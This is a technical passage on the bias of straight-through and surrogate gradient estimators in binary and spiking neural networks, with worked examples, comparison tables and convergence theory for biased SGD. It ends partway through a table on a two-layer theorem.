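This is the noise-matched STE for ±1 units, and one backward pass computes it for all n units. The straight-line assumption is the only approximation in Shekhovtsov and Yanush's derivation, so it is the only source of bias. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) therefore describes the STE as an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation of the gradient.

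For example, take two units with loss L = ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1)². Let F be the logistic sigmoid, with a₁ = 1 and x₂ held at −1. Then F(a₁) = 0.731 and F′(a₁) = 0.197.

| Value of x₁ | Loss | Slope ∂L/∂x₁ | STE | Flip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.393 | −0.786 |
| −1 | 4.5 | −3 | −1.180 | −0.786 |

The flip estimate is exact in both rows. The STE averages 0.731 × (−0.393) + 0.269 × (−1.180) = −0.605, so its bias is 0.18.

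The exact loss difference is the integral of the slope from −1 to +1. The STE uses the slope only at the two endpoints and weights each by the probability that the unit takes that value. For a quadratic loss, equal weights would give the correct average slope, which is −2 here. The STE is therefore unbiased for a quadratic loss when the unit fires with probability ½, and its relative error grows as that probability moves toward 0 or 1.

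### A loss of x² on a unit that outputs ±1

In a simple example from Shekhovtsov and Yanush, a single unit outputs x = ±1 and the loss is L(x) = x². The loss is 1 for either output, so the expected loss is 1 for every a and the true gradient is 0.

The slope of x² is 2x, so the STE returns 4F′(a) when the unit outputs +1 and −4F′(a) when it outputs −1. Its average is

E[ĝ] = 4F′(a)(2F(a) − 1)

With logistic noise and a = 1, this is 4 × 0.197 × 0.462 ≈ 0.36, all of which is bias because the true gradient is zero.

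| a | Firing probability | Average STE gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.363 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.363 |
| 1.32 | 0.789 | 0.385 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.164 |

The average gradient has the same sign as a, so gradient descent moves a towards zero. Training would make the unit as random as possible, although this would not lower the loss. The STE moves the unit's average output towards 0, where the continuous curve x² has its minimum, even though the unit can never output 0.

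The loss can also be written as the constant 1 instead of x². The two formulas agree at +1 and −1, so every run of the network gives the same loss with either one. But the slope of a constant is zero, so the STE now always returns 0 and the bias is gone. The bias therefore depends on how the loss formula behaves between the discrete values, where the network never operates.

In an example that Shekhovtsov and Yanush take from Tokui and Sato, the STE gets both the sign and the size of the gradient wrong. For a unit that outputs 0 or 1, let L(x) = x − sin(2πx). The loss is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the true derivative with respect to the firing probability is 1. The slope of L is 1 − 2π ≈ −5.28 at both points, so the STE returns −5.28 on every draw, with zero variance. (The paper prints the slope as −1, an arithmetic error.) Rewriting the loss as L(x) = x makes the estimate exact.

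Some objectives can be evaluated only at discrete values. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* deals with such a case. To use an STE there, one would have to make up values of the objective between the discrete points, and the gradient would depend on the values chosen.

### When the bias is zero

The STE is unbiased if the loss is multilinear, meaning that it changes linearly with each unit's output when the other outputs stay fixed. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is multilinear, but x₁² is not. The linear losses discussed earlier are a special case in which the STE also has no variance. Walker and colleagues likewise obtain the classical STE for the last layer by assuming that the loss is linear in the output neurons.

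Every function of binary variables can take a multilinear form, and that form is unique. In principle, then, rewriting the loss can always remove the bias in one layer. A general multilinear polynomial in n units has 2ⁿ coefficients, however, so this is rarely practical. For squared error it is easy, because x² can simply become 1 wherever it occurs. For L(x) = ‖Wx − y‖², where W is a weight matrix and y is the target, Shekhovtsov and Yanush give the corrected loss

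L̃(x) = ‖Wx − y‖² − Σᵢ xᵢ²‖Wᵢ‖² + Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²

where Wᵢ is the column of weights leaving unit i. The two added sums cancel whenever every xᵢ is ±1, but they change the slopes.

In the two-unit example, the same substitution turns ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² into 1.5 + x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂. The slope with respect to x₁ is then x₂ − 1 = −2 for either value of x₁, so the STE gives the exact gradient, 2 × 0.197 × (−2) = −0.786.

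*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the bias is low when the average of f(X) is close to f of the average X, and high otherwise. The first half holds exactly for multilinear functions of independent units. The second half is less reliable, because the bias depends on the function's slopes and the rule compares only its values. For x² at a = 0, the average of the square is 1 and the square of the average is 0, which is the largest possible gap, yet the bias is zero.

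### Why width helps

In a wide layer each unit has a small share in the next layer's input, so flipping it moves the loss only a short way along its curve, and a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose the loss is ½u², where u = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n. Let r be the part of u that comes from the units other than i. Leaving out the common factor F′(aᵢ), the exact difference and its STE substitute are

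exact: 2r/√n

STE: 2r/√n + 2xᵢ/n

The error is 2/n in size, while the exact value is typically around 2/√n because r is usually of order 1. The relative error is therefore about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 units and 1% for 10,000.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove a general result of this kind. If the weights are initialised randomly and scaled so that the squared weights into each output add up to 1, the expected rate at which the loss's slopes change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The guarantee holds at initialisation, but training can build up a few large weights, and then flipping some units no longer has a small effect.

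### When the estimate points the right way

An estimate of the wrong size can still be useful if it has the right sign. Suppose the slope ∂L/∂xᵢ changes by at most K when xᵢ changes by 1. Then the straight-line assumption puts the loss difference wrong by at most 2K, and the average STE has the right sign for unit i whenever

|E[∂L/∂xᵢ]| > K

In the two-unit example, K is 1 and the average slope is −1.54, so the sign is guaranteed to be correct. For x², K is 2 and the average slope is 2(2F(a) − 1), which is always less than 2 in magnitude. The condition therefore never holds, as expected when the true gradient is zero.

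Shekhovtsov and Yanush state that if this condition holds for every unit, the whole gradient estimate points the right way in any network. Their proof is valid for a single training example when each unit has its own weights. When several units or examples share a weight, its gradient is the sum of their contributions, and small errors can give that sum the wrong sign. Suppose K is 1 and two units contribute 3.5 and −3 to the true gradient of a shared weight, so the total is 0.5. If the STE's estimates are 2.7 and −3.7, both have the right sign and satisfy the condition, but they add up to −1.0.

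### Mismatched slopes and missing noise

Using a slope other than F′ multiplies each unit's estimate by a positive number. With one example and separate weights, this can't change the sign of any unit's estimate, but it can change which units contribute most to the update. If the noise-matched STE points the wrong way for some units, a mismatched slope may make their share large enough that the whole update points the wrong way.

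Shekhovtsov and Yanush also claim that if the noise-matched STE is unbiased, the expected estimate never points against the true gradient, whatever positive slopes are used. The proof assumes that a product of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, which is not generally true. The earlier example with two training examples and one shared weight is a counterexample. If the slopes 0.9 and 0.1 match the noise and the losses are linear, the true gradient is 0.7, but using a slope of 1 for both examples gives an expected estimate of −1.

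In practice, a mismatch between the STE and the noise can make training diverge. Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers and logistic noise on CIFAR-10, under each of three kinds of data augmentation. The noise-matched STE trained stably in all three settings. The clipped identity, whose slope matches uniform noise, diverged in two, even though an automatic search had given it a smaller learning rate.

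Removing the noise from the forward pass adds the selection bias described earlier, which can make the update raise the expected loss. One example is the loss L = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − 1.5) with all three inputs a equal to 0.1. The loss is multilinear, so the noise-matched STE is unbiased. Each output averages 0.05, so the average slope for x₁ is 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4. A deterministic network always outputs +1 for all three units, so its slope for x₁ is +0.5. Its slopes for x₂ and x₃ have the right sign, but the error for x₁ outweighs them, and the update raises the expected loss.

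This example also limits Shekhovtsov and Yanush's conclusion that the deterministic version always correlates positively with the true gradient when the loss is multilinear. Their bound accounts for changes in a unit's slope caused by that unit's own output, but not for changes caused by other units. Even when the units are predictable enough for the deterministic and noise-matched versions to agree, the STE is still biased.

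### Bias and variance of a single unit

For one unit that outputs 0 or 1 with firing probability p, Shekhovtsov gives closed formulas for the STE's average and variance. The true derivative with respect to p is L(1) − L(0), and

average = (1 − p)L′(0) + pL′(1)

variance = p(1 − p)(L′(1) − L′(0))²

For a quadratic loss, these formulas give a bias of c(p − ½) and a variance of c²p(1 − p), where c is the curvature, equal to the difference between the two slopes. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is c²/4 for every p. The bias is zero and the variance is largest at p = ½, and as the unit becomes more deterministic, the bias grows in magnitude and the variance shrinks toward zero.

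The two-unit network from the start of the report has c = 4, p = 0.731 and a true derivative of 1. The table compares the STE with several alternatives for the network's hidden unit. DARN divides the STE by twice the probability of the value that occurred, which weights the unit's two possible values equally and removes the bias for quadratic losses. MuProp (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2015) takes the slope of the loss at the unit's average output and adds a REINFORCE estimate of the part of the gradient that this linear approximation leaves out. It is unbiased for any loss.

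| Estimator | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip estimate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DARN | 1 | 0 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| MuProp | 1 | 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Noise-matched STE | 1.92 | 0.92 | 3.15 | 4.00 |

The STE is the worst of the five here because a single unit controls the whole output and the loss curves sharply between that unit's two values. With many units that each have little effect, the ranking reverses. For the earlier loss that counts how many units fire, the STE is exact, while the variance of REINFORCE grows with every added unit.

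DARN is not always an improvement either. Shekhovtsov gives the example L(x) = |x + 0.9| for a unit that outputs +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise. The true derivative is 1.8. The STE matches it exactly on average, because the unit is almost always on the long straight part of the curve, while DARN averages 0.

Plain Gumbel-Softmax, which uses the smoothed step in both passes, has a similar trade-off to its straight-through version. Shekhovtsov proves that its bias shrinks in proportion to the temperature τ while its variance grows as 1/τ. At low temperatures almost every draw gives a gradient near zero, but rare draws give one of order 1/τ.

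BayesBiNN, a method for binary weights, nevertheless trained large networks at a temperature of τ = 10⁻¹⁰. Shekhovtsov traced this to a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ in the code, of the kind used to avoid dividing by zero. At that temperature the constant dominated the formula and turned the estimator into a deterministic STE, with zero variance and more bias than the version with noise.

### Measurements against unbiased estimators

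Shekhovtsov and Yanush measured the bias in an autoencoder that has a single layer of binary units and compresses text documents into codes of 8, 64 or 256 bits. They trained it on word counts from 11,269 newsgroup posts. For the reference gradient, they averaged 1,000 samples of ARM, an unbiased estimator related to REINFORCE but with much lower variance. At regular points during a training run, they compared single samples of each estimator with this reference.

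With short codes, the biased estimators consistently pointed in the wrong direction. The noise-matched STE was more accurate than the identity STE and the deterministic version, and all three improved with more bits, as the analysis of width predicts.

They also trained the autoencoder with each estimator for 1,000 epochs and then switched to ARM with 10 samples. With 8 and 64 bits, training with the noise-matched and deterministic STEs appeared to stall, and the loss sometimes rose, but it fell rapidly after the switch. Shekhovtsov and Yanush explain that the biased estimators brought the weights close to a good solution but kept them from reaching it, and that an unbiased estimator could quickly correct the accumulated error. This suggests training with the STE first and finishing with an unbiased estimator.

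Shekhovtsov and colleagues made a similar comparison in a classifier with three layers of five binary units, small enough to compute the gradient exactly. With few samples, a biased estimator could be far more accurate than an unbiased one, but its error levelled off at its bias as the number of samples grew. Their own method, PSA, keeps the flips but linearises the effect of one layer on the next. One PSA sample was at least as accurate as 1,000 ARM samples. The STE was less accurate than PSA, as expected with only five units per layer, and the errors grew with depth.

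Gu and colleagues compared final results instead of gradients. One group of tasks involved completing an image from partial information, and the other involved generating handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder. Each hidden layer has 200 binary units. The scores are negative log-likelihoods or bounds on them, so lower is better.

| Task | REINFORCE with variance reduction | MuProp, best version | Noise-matched STE | DARN |
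|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of a digit, 2 layers | 63.2 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Lower half of a digit, 3 layers | 100.6 | 57.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Facial expressions, 2 layers | 38.2 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 27.6 |
| Generating digits, 1 layer | 113.5 | 113.1 | 129.4 | 112.4 |
| Generating digits, 2 layers | 99.7 | 100.4 | 119.9 | 103.5 |
| Generating digits, 3 layers | 97.5 | 98.6 | 116.7 | 99.3 |

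The STE was best or nearly best at completing images but clearly worst at generating digits. The layers had the same width in both tasks, so width alone doesn't determine whether the bias matters. With one layer, DARN used the same slopes as the STE and scored 17 points better, so the curvature of the loss is a likely cause of the difference.

Good unbiased estimators for such models have little room to improve. Tokui and Sato, in *Evaluating the Variance of Likelihood-Ratio Gradient Estimators* (2017), used the flip estimate as the optimum for variational learning and found that modern estimators came close to it.

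Shekhovtsov later repeated the digit-generation experiment, training with the STE or DARN for 5,000 epochs and then switching to ARM with 10 samples. DARN had accumulated much less bias by the switch but overfitted the training data. Starting with the STE gave better final results on both training and test data.

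## How the bias behaves in deep and recurrent networks

For one layer of random units, the STE makes only one approximation, which is to treat the loss as linear between a unit's two values. In a deeper network, flipping a unit also changes the firing probabilities of the units above it, and the STE treats these changes as linear too. It repeats this approximation at every layer between a weight and the loss, and in a recurrent network it can also repeat it at every time step.

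### The straight-through estimator in a deep network

Shekhovtsov and colleagues first derive their own estimator, PSA (path sample-analytic), and then simplify it into the deep STE.

Suppose unit i in one layer flips. Given the pattern in that layer, the units in the next layer fire independently, so the probability of the pattern that occurred there is a product p₁p₂…pₙ with one factor per unit. The flip changes the factors to p′₁, p′₂, …, p′ₙ. PSA approximates the difference between the two products by changing one factor at a time:

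p₁p₂…pₙ − p′₁p′₂…p′ₙ ≈ Σⱼ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ) · (product of the other pₖ)

Suppose two independent units each have their probability of being on fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The probability that both are on falls by exactly 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, while the approximation gives a fall of 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The error of 0.01 is the product of the two changes, so it is small when a flip barely affects each unit, as in a wide layer. The error biases the gradient only if the expected loss depends on the combination of the two outputs and not just on each one separately.

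Each term in the sum changes a single unit in the next layer, so the same step applies to that unit, and so on up to the last layer. There PSA computes the loss again with each unit flipped. For layer l of L, the estimate is a matrix product:

ĝ = D · Δˡ⁺¹ · … · Δᴸ · d

D contains the derivatives of layer l's firing probabilities with respect to its weights. Each Δ contains the changes pⱼ − p′ⱼ caused by flips in the layer below, and d contains the changes in the loss. Multiplying from right to left takes one backward pass, and computation grows with network size at the same rate as in ordinary backpropagation. PSA's backward pass took 0.056 seconds for a batch of 64 images, compared with 0.011 seconds for the STE.

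The STE approximates each change in firing probability, F(a) − F(a′), by F′(a)·(a − a′), and linearises the loss as in the one-layer case. The product then becomes ordinary backpropagation with noise-matched slopes. An STE gradient for layer l therefore contains L − l linearised layers and one linearised loss.

Consider a chain with one unit per layer, where each unit's input is the output of the unit below, either +1 or −1. As in the earlier example of one neuron feeding another, the STE underestimates the effect of a flip on the next unit's firing probability by 15%. These errors multiply, so over ten links the estimate falls to about a fifth of the correct value. PSA is exact here because there are no products to approximate.

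Each gradient in this chain still has the correct sign because it follows a single path. In a wider network, a weight's gradient is a sum over many paths, and if some terms shrink more than others, the sum can change sign.

### Gradient accuracy by layer

Shekhovtsov and colleagues also measured the gradient error in each layer of the earlier classifier with three layers of five binary units. After one epoch of training, they measured the root mean squared error relative to the length of the true gradient. PSA had no bias in the last hidden layer, as the derivation predicts, and had lower error than the STE in all three layers.

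Depth harms unbiased estimators even more than biased ones. As Shekhovtsov and colleagues added layers of five units, the variance of the unbiased estimators in the first layer grew much faster than the errors of PSA and the STE. Widening the layers reduced the bias of both PSA and the STE.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients in the first layer at epochs 1, 100 and 2,000. This is 1 when the two point the same way and negative when a small descent step using the estimate would raise the loss. Some estimators with high bias consistently failed to give a descent direction, while those with high variance often pointed the wrong way by chance. The linear approximations are less accurate late in training, when the units are more predictable, but the gradient is also smaller by then.

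The exact gradient is intractable for the network with eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is indirect. PSA and the noise-matched STE trained almost identically, which suggests that linearising the firing probabilities and the loss does little harm in large layers. The comparison doesn't test the approximation of products, which both methods make. Even with a separate baseline for each training example, REINFORCE and MuProp needed learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller, and they made barely as much progress in 1,000 epochs as the biased methods made in 10.

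### Conditions for zero bias at any depth

Walker and colleagues looked for conditions under which the bias disappears however many layers there are. In their model, neuron i fires with probability Φ(hᵢ/σᵢ), where hᵢ is its total input, σᵢ is the size of its noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. Their theorem states that the STE is unbiased if three conditions hold:

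- **Linear firing:** each neuron's firing probability is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons below it.
- **Steady outputs:** each output neuron's firing probability, given the last hidden layer, equals its average over all patterns in that layer.
- **Linear loss:** the loss is linear in the output neurons.

Taken literally, the steady-output condition is too strong to be useful. Every hidden pattern has a positive probability, so the output neurons' firing probabilities could not depend on the hidden layer at all, and the true gradient for all hidden weights would be zero. The condition is also unnecessary if the loss is linear and every firing curve is straight over the range of inputs that occurs. For example, suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.3 + 0.4x and the output neuron above it fires with probability 0.2 + 0.5z, where x and z are the 0-or-1 signals they receive.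 If the loss is twice the output, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the expected loss by 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. The STE gives exactly this value, although the output's firing probability varies between 0.2 and 0.7.

The curve must be straight. In the single-unit chain, each firing probability depends on only one input, so it automatically meets the linear-firing condition, but the STE's gradient estimate is still 15% too low at each link.

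The theorem is more useful as a guide to reducing the bias. A curve is nearly straight over a short range, and Φ is straightest around zero. A line with the slope of Φ at zero overstates its rise between −0.5 and 0.5 by 4%, but between −2 and 2 by 67%. Walker and colleagues therefore penalise

Σᵢ E[(hᵢ/σᵢ)²]

which measures how far each neuron's input strays from zero relative to its noise. The penalty has to be weak, because at zero every neuron would fire at random regardless of its input.

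They justify the penalty with a lower bound on the probability that all the inputs stay within a distance ε of their averages:

1 − (1/ε²) · Σᵢ Var(hᵢ/σᵢ)

This bound is uninformative for large networks. With 1,000 neurons, each with a variance of 0.01, and ε = 0.5, it equals −39. However, the argument for keeping inputs small relative to the noise does not depend on the bound.

In practice, the penalty comes from a Bayesian treatment of the weights. Each weight has a normal distribution with a trainable mean, which supplies the noise. Training then includes a term that keeps these distributions close to a prior, and Walker and colleagues apply this term to each neuron's total input instead of to individual weights. It becomes

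½ Σᵢ ln(1 + (mᵢ/σᵢ)²)

where mᵢ is the neuron's input computed from the average weights. They multiplied the term by 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10 and the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), and by 10⁻¹⁰ on DVS Gesture, a set of hand gestures recorded with an event camera. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's inputs to a standard average and spread.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | DVS Gesture | SHD |
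|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method, with noise and penalty | 88.0% | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Bayesian method, without the penalty | 45.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Surrogate gradients with batch normalisation | 91.1% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| Surrogate gradients without normalisation, better of two widths | not tested | 90.3% | 72.1% |

The penalty clearly matters, but the experiments can't show that it works by reducing bias, because Walker and colleagues measured accuracy and gradient size, not bias. Without the penalty, the gradients in their CIFAR-10 network shrank towards zero in the deeper layers, which alone could explain the poor accuracy. Keeping inputs near zero prevents this, because the slope of Φ is largest there.

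Another result points away from bias as the main factor. On CIFAR-10, a version with the penalty and a fixed noise level but no noise in the forward pass reached 90.3% accuracy, better than the full method, even though removing the forward noise adds the selection bias described earlier. Walker and colleagues suggest that the lower variance more than compensated for the added bias.

In tests of different ways to weight the loss's slopes at a neuron's two values, 0 and 1, three methods performed similarly: weighting the slopes equally, weighting them by the firing probability (the ordinary STE), and using only the slope at the likelier value. The STE did slightly better than the other two. Always using the slope at 0 was worse, and always using the slope at 1 was worst, probably because silent neurons then pass back no gradient.

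### A surrogate gradient with the wrong sign

Gygax and Zenke constructed a five-weight network in which the surrogate gradient for one weight has the wrong sign. All its units are steep sigmoids, so it has a true gradient for comparison. With σ as the logistic sigmoid, the forward pass is

g = σ(100wx)

h₁ = σ(100v₁g) and h₂ = σ(100v₂g)

y = σ(100(u₁h₁ + u₂h₂))

The input x is 1 and the weights are w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. This gives g = 0.5, h₁ = σ(2.5) = 0.924, h₂ = σ(5) = 0.993 and y = 0.00099. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid with steepness 25 instead of 100.

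The weight w affects y along two paths, one through h₁ that raises y and one through h₂ that lowers it. The derivative is a positive number times

u₁v₁·s(v₁g) + u₂v₂·s(v₂g)

where s(z) = σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) and β is the steepness. This sum determines the sign.

| Quantity | True gradient, β = 100 | Surrogate, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| s(v₁g), on the path through h₁ | 0.0701 | 0.2271 |
| s(v₂g), on the path through h₂ | 0.0066 | 0.1731 |
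| Deciding sum, 0.05·s(v₁g) − 0.1·s(v₂g) | +0.0028 | −0.0060 |
| Derivative of y with respect to w | +0.70 | −2.98 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.001 raises y from 0.00099 to 0.00196, which confirms that the true gradient is positive. If y were the loss, gradient descent on w with the surrogate would therefore increase it.

The path through h₂ has twice the weight of the path through h₁, so the sum is positive only if s(v₁g) is more than twice s(v₂g). In the real network, s(v₁g) is more than ten times s(v₂g), because h₂ is almost saturated and hardly responds to g. The flatter surrogate gives h₂ nearly as much slope as h₁, so the ratio falls to 1.3. Any surrogate steepness below about 42 gives the wrong sign at these weights.

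A small enough step on all five weights would still lower y, although a step on w alone would raise it. This is because the surrogate derivatives for v₁, v₂, u₁ and u₂ all have the correct sign, and the cosine similarity between the full surrogate gradient and the true one is positive, at about 0.19.

*Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how the surrogate's slope affects deeper networks, also using a smooth network as the reference. A steeper surrogate inflates the gradient, and the errors in both magnitude and direction accumulate over the layers. This distortion is systematic, so averaging over more samples would not remove it, although the paper describes the resulting weight updates as effectively random.

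### Why there is usually no surrogate loss

The loop test described earlier shows that surrogate gradients in a deterministic network are generally not the gradient of any function, because their integral around a closed path need not be zero. Gygax and Zenke found a nonzero integral for their five-weight network and thought a different surrogate was unlikely to change this result.

For the simpler network y = v·S(w) from the earlier worked loop, we can prove that no nonzero surrogate would pass the test. The surrogate derivatives are v·h(w) with respect to w and S(w) with respect to v. If both came from one function, the derivative of the first with respect to v would equal the derivative of the second with respect to w. These are h(w) and 0, so they differ wherever the surrogate h is nonzero.

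This contradicts a common description of the method. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, for example, describes surrogate training as gradient descent on a "virtual surrogate loss", a phrase it credits to Neftci and colleagues. In general no such loss exists, so the usual guarantee that gradient descent approaches a flat point of its loss, such as a local minimum, does not apply.

Some networks with one trainable layer are exceptions. The perceptron's update (H(a) − t)x, where H is the step function and t the desired output, is the exact gradient of max(0, a) − ta. The problem arises when one trainable layer feeds another, because the backward pass then treats a unit as smooth for the weights below it and as a step for the weights above it.

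The loop test also does not show that training fails. For two weights p and q, the update direction (p + q, q − p) is not the gradient of any function, because its first part rises with q while its second part falls with p. But subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights always brings them closer to (0, 0), which lowers p² + q².

Following the gradient of a well-defined loss does not ensure success either. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Shekhovtsov and colleagues included four methods that replace the binary network with a smooth approximation and follow the gradient of the approximation's loss. All four reduced the approximate loss very well, but the expected loss of the binary network stalled or rose. Gygax and Zenke mention starting from a surrogate loss as an option when stronger guarantees are needed, but note that this would optimise a smoothed version of the problem.

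### Bias over many time steps

In a spiking network, the gradient bias depends more on the number of surrogate factors on each path from a weight to the loss than on the number of time steps. The steps through time in the current and membrane potential contribute exact linear factors, and a surrogate factor enters only where the path passes through a spike. In a feedforward network with the reset path cut, every path therefore contains one surrogate factor per layer, however long the simulation runs. If each factor is 10% too large, the gradient through three layers is 33% too large.

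Recurrent connections remove this limit because a path can pass through a spike, return to the same layer and pass through another spike at a later step. With the same 10% error at each spike, the gradient along a path through 100 spikes would be about 13,800 times too large. This fits Zenke and Vogels' finding that tall surrogates do the most damage when gradients flow through recurrent connections.

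*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* measures gradient errors over time in agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules. It starts with a random walk that moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise. After t steps the expected position is t(2p − 1), so the exact derivative with respect to p is 2t. The paper compares this derivative with Gumbel-Softmax estimates over 50 steps at p = 0.4.

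At a temperature of 0.1, the average estimate was close to the exact value at every step, but single estimates varied enormously. At a temperature of 1, single estimates varied little, but their average moved steadily further from the exact value. The paper describes this as bias compounding over time. In this model, though, the errors only add up. By calculation, each step contributes about 1.37 on average instead of 2, so after 50 steps the estimate averages about 68 instead of 100. The relative error is the same 32% after one step as after 50. The noise-matched STE would be unbiased here because the final position is a linear function of the coin flips.

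Relative errors can grow when later events depend on earlier ones. The paper tested this on two economic simulations, using as its reference finite differences computed by changing each parameter slightly in both directions and averaging the resulting differences over many runs. In a model of workers choosing which firm to join, the surrogate-based gradients of average output closely followed the reference for all eight parameters at every time step.

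Sugarscape simulates 100 agents searching a 50 × 50 grid for sugar. The gradients of average wealth with respect to the metabolism and initial wealth parameters were accurate throughout. The gradients with respect to the probabilities that set how far agents can see were accurate at first, but then drifted from the reference and became noisier.

It is unclear whether the straight-through estimator that handles these probabilities causes the drift. The true gradients are small, which makes noise more prominent. The implementation also ignores that an agent that can see further will move to different places and then see different surroundings. That omission would matter more the longer the simulation runs. The gradients were still useful for fitting the model to data.

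Gygax and Zenke made a more direct measurement in a spiking network with 128 hidden neurons, on the kind of artificial spike-timing task that Zenke and Vogels used. They averaged the surrogate gradients from 100 noisy runs and compared the average with the surrogate gradient of the noise-free network. The two directions differed only slightly, both before training and after 200 epochs. The comparison measures the selection bias from using a single spike pattern, but not the linearisation error, because both gradients contain that error.

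Surrogate gradients have worked even in long simulations. Gygax and Zenke trained a feedforward network to reproduce a picture as 200 spike trains over 198 time steps, and it learned the task both with and without noise. Their networks with three recurrent layers, which ran for 350 steps, reached about 85% accuracy on the Spiking Heidelberg Digits.

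## When a biased gradient still lowers the loss

A biased gradient can still lead training to the same solution as the true gradient, but it can also stop training short of that solution or push training away from it. General optimisation theory gives conditions that distinguish these cases. A few theorems establish similar conditions for STEs, but only in very small networks.

### Proportional bias and constant bias

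Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with an estimated gradient, usually computed from a few training examples at a time. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write the estimate as the true gradient ∇f(x) plus a bias b(x) plus noise that averages to zero. Here f is the loss and x is the list of weights. They assume that

‖b(x)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(x)‖² + ζ²

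with m below 1. The first term allows a bias that shrinks along with the gradient. The constant ζ² allows a bias that remains even where the gradient is zero. They also assume that the loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.

If the noise variance is at most σ² and the step size γ is small enough, one step changes the loss on average by at most

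−(γ/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (γ/2)ζ² + (γ²/2)Lσ²

Far from a solution, the gradient is large, so the first term dominates and the loss falls. Closer to a solution, the gradient shrinks until ζ² cancels the progress. Averaged over a long run, the squared length of the gradient is at most ζ²/(1 − m) plus a noise term. A smaller step size reduces the noise term but not ζ²/(1 − m).

For example, let f(x) = ½x². The true gradient is x, and the minimum is at x = 0. The table shows where gradient descent ends up when it uses each of four gradient estimates.

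| Estimate | Final x | Squared gradient there | m | ζ² | Floor ζ²/(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5x | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| x + 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5x + 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Halving the gradient only slows training, while adding 0.1 to it moves the end point. Doing both moves the end point twice as far as adding 0.1 alone. Ajalloeian and Stich show that no better floor is possible in general, and the bound is exact in every row here.

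A constant bias can also make gradient descent diverge. For example, if a loss rises with slope 1 everywhere to the right of x = 1 and the estimator subtracts 2 from the gradient, the estimate there is −1. Every step from that region then moves x further right and raises the loss, for any step size.

A large proportional bias, by contrast, does not necessarily prevent convergence. Some distributed training systems send only the largest entries of each gradient to reduce communication. Keeping the largest 10 of 100 entries gives m of at most 0.9 and ζ² = 0, so training still reaches a point where the gradient is zero, though it may take about ten times as many steps.

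The STE produces both kinds of bias. In the chain of ten single-unit links described earlier, its estimate was about a fifth of the true gradient. As long as that fraction holds, the bias is proportional, with m = 0.64. The STE also showed constant bias for the loss x² on a ±1 unit, where its estimate averaged 0.36 although the true gradient was zero. The autoencoders that stalled under the STE and improved after a switch to an unbiased estimator behaved as if they had reached the floor set by constant bias.

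### Direction matters more than size

The condition m < 1 is too strict for surrogates with the wrong scale. An estimate of 3∇f points in exactly the right direction, but its bias is twice as long as the gradient, so m would be 4. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare eight conditions from earlier work and prove that a new one is weaker than all of them. Its main part is

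⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ b‖∇f‖² − c

where g is the estimate and b and c are now constants. The left side is an inner product, which is positive when the average estimate lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. The floor becomes c/b. For 3∇f, b = 3 and c = 0, so there is no floor. For the last row of the table, b = 0.25 and c = 0.01, which gives 0.04 again.

A further condition limits the average squared length of g, because a long step in a good direction can overshoot. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, g = −∇f satisfies the length limit, but it raises the loss because a descent step subtracts g.

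Applying this theory to an STE requires a smooth loss. The staircase loss of a deterministic network isn't smooth, so f has to be the expected loss of a noisy network or, in suitable cases, the population loss. One then has to find b and c for all the weights that training might pass through. Yin and colleagues did essentially this for one small network.

### The two-layer theorem

The network in Yin and colleagues receives k patches of n numbers each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It applies the same trainable filter w to every patch, outputs 1 for each patch where the result is positive, and adds up these outputs with trainable weights v:

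y = Σᵢ vᵢ · step(zᵢ · w)

The correct answers y* come from a network of the same form with fixed weights w* and v*. Training minimises the population loss, which is the expected value of ½(y − y*)² over the inputs.

Since the step depends only on the sign of zᵢ · w, the length of w has no effect, and the loss depends on w only through its angle θ to w*. Descending the true gradient therefore rotates w towards w*. Suppose w = (1, 0), w* = (0, 1), and v = v* with length 1. The formulas of Yin and colleagues then give these average gradients for w:

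| Substitute derivative | Average gradient for w |
|---|---|
| None (true population gradient) | (0, −0.159) |
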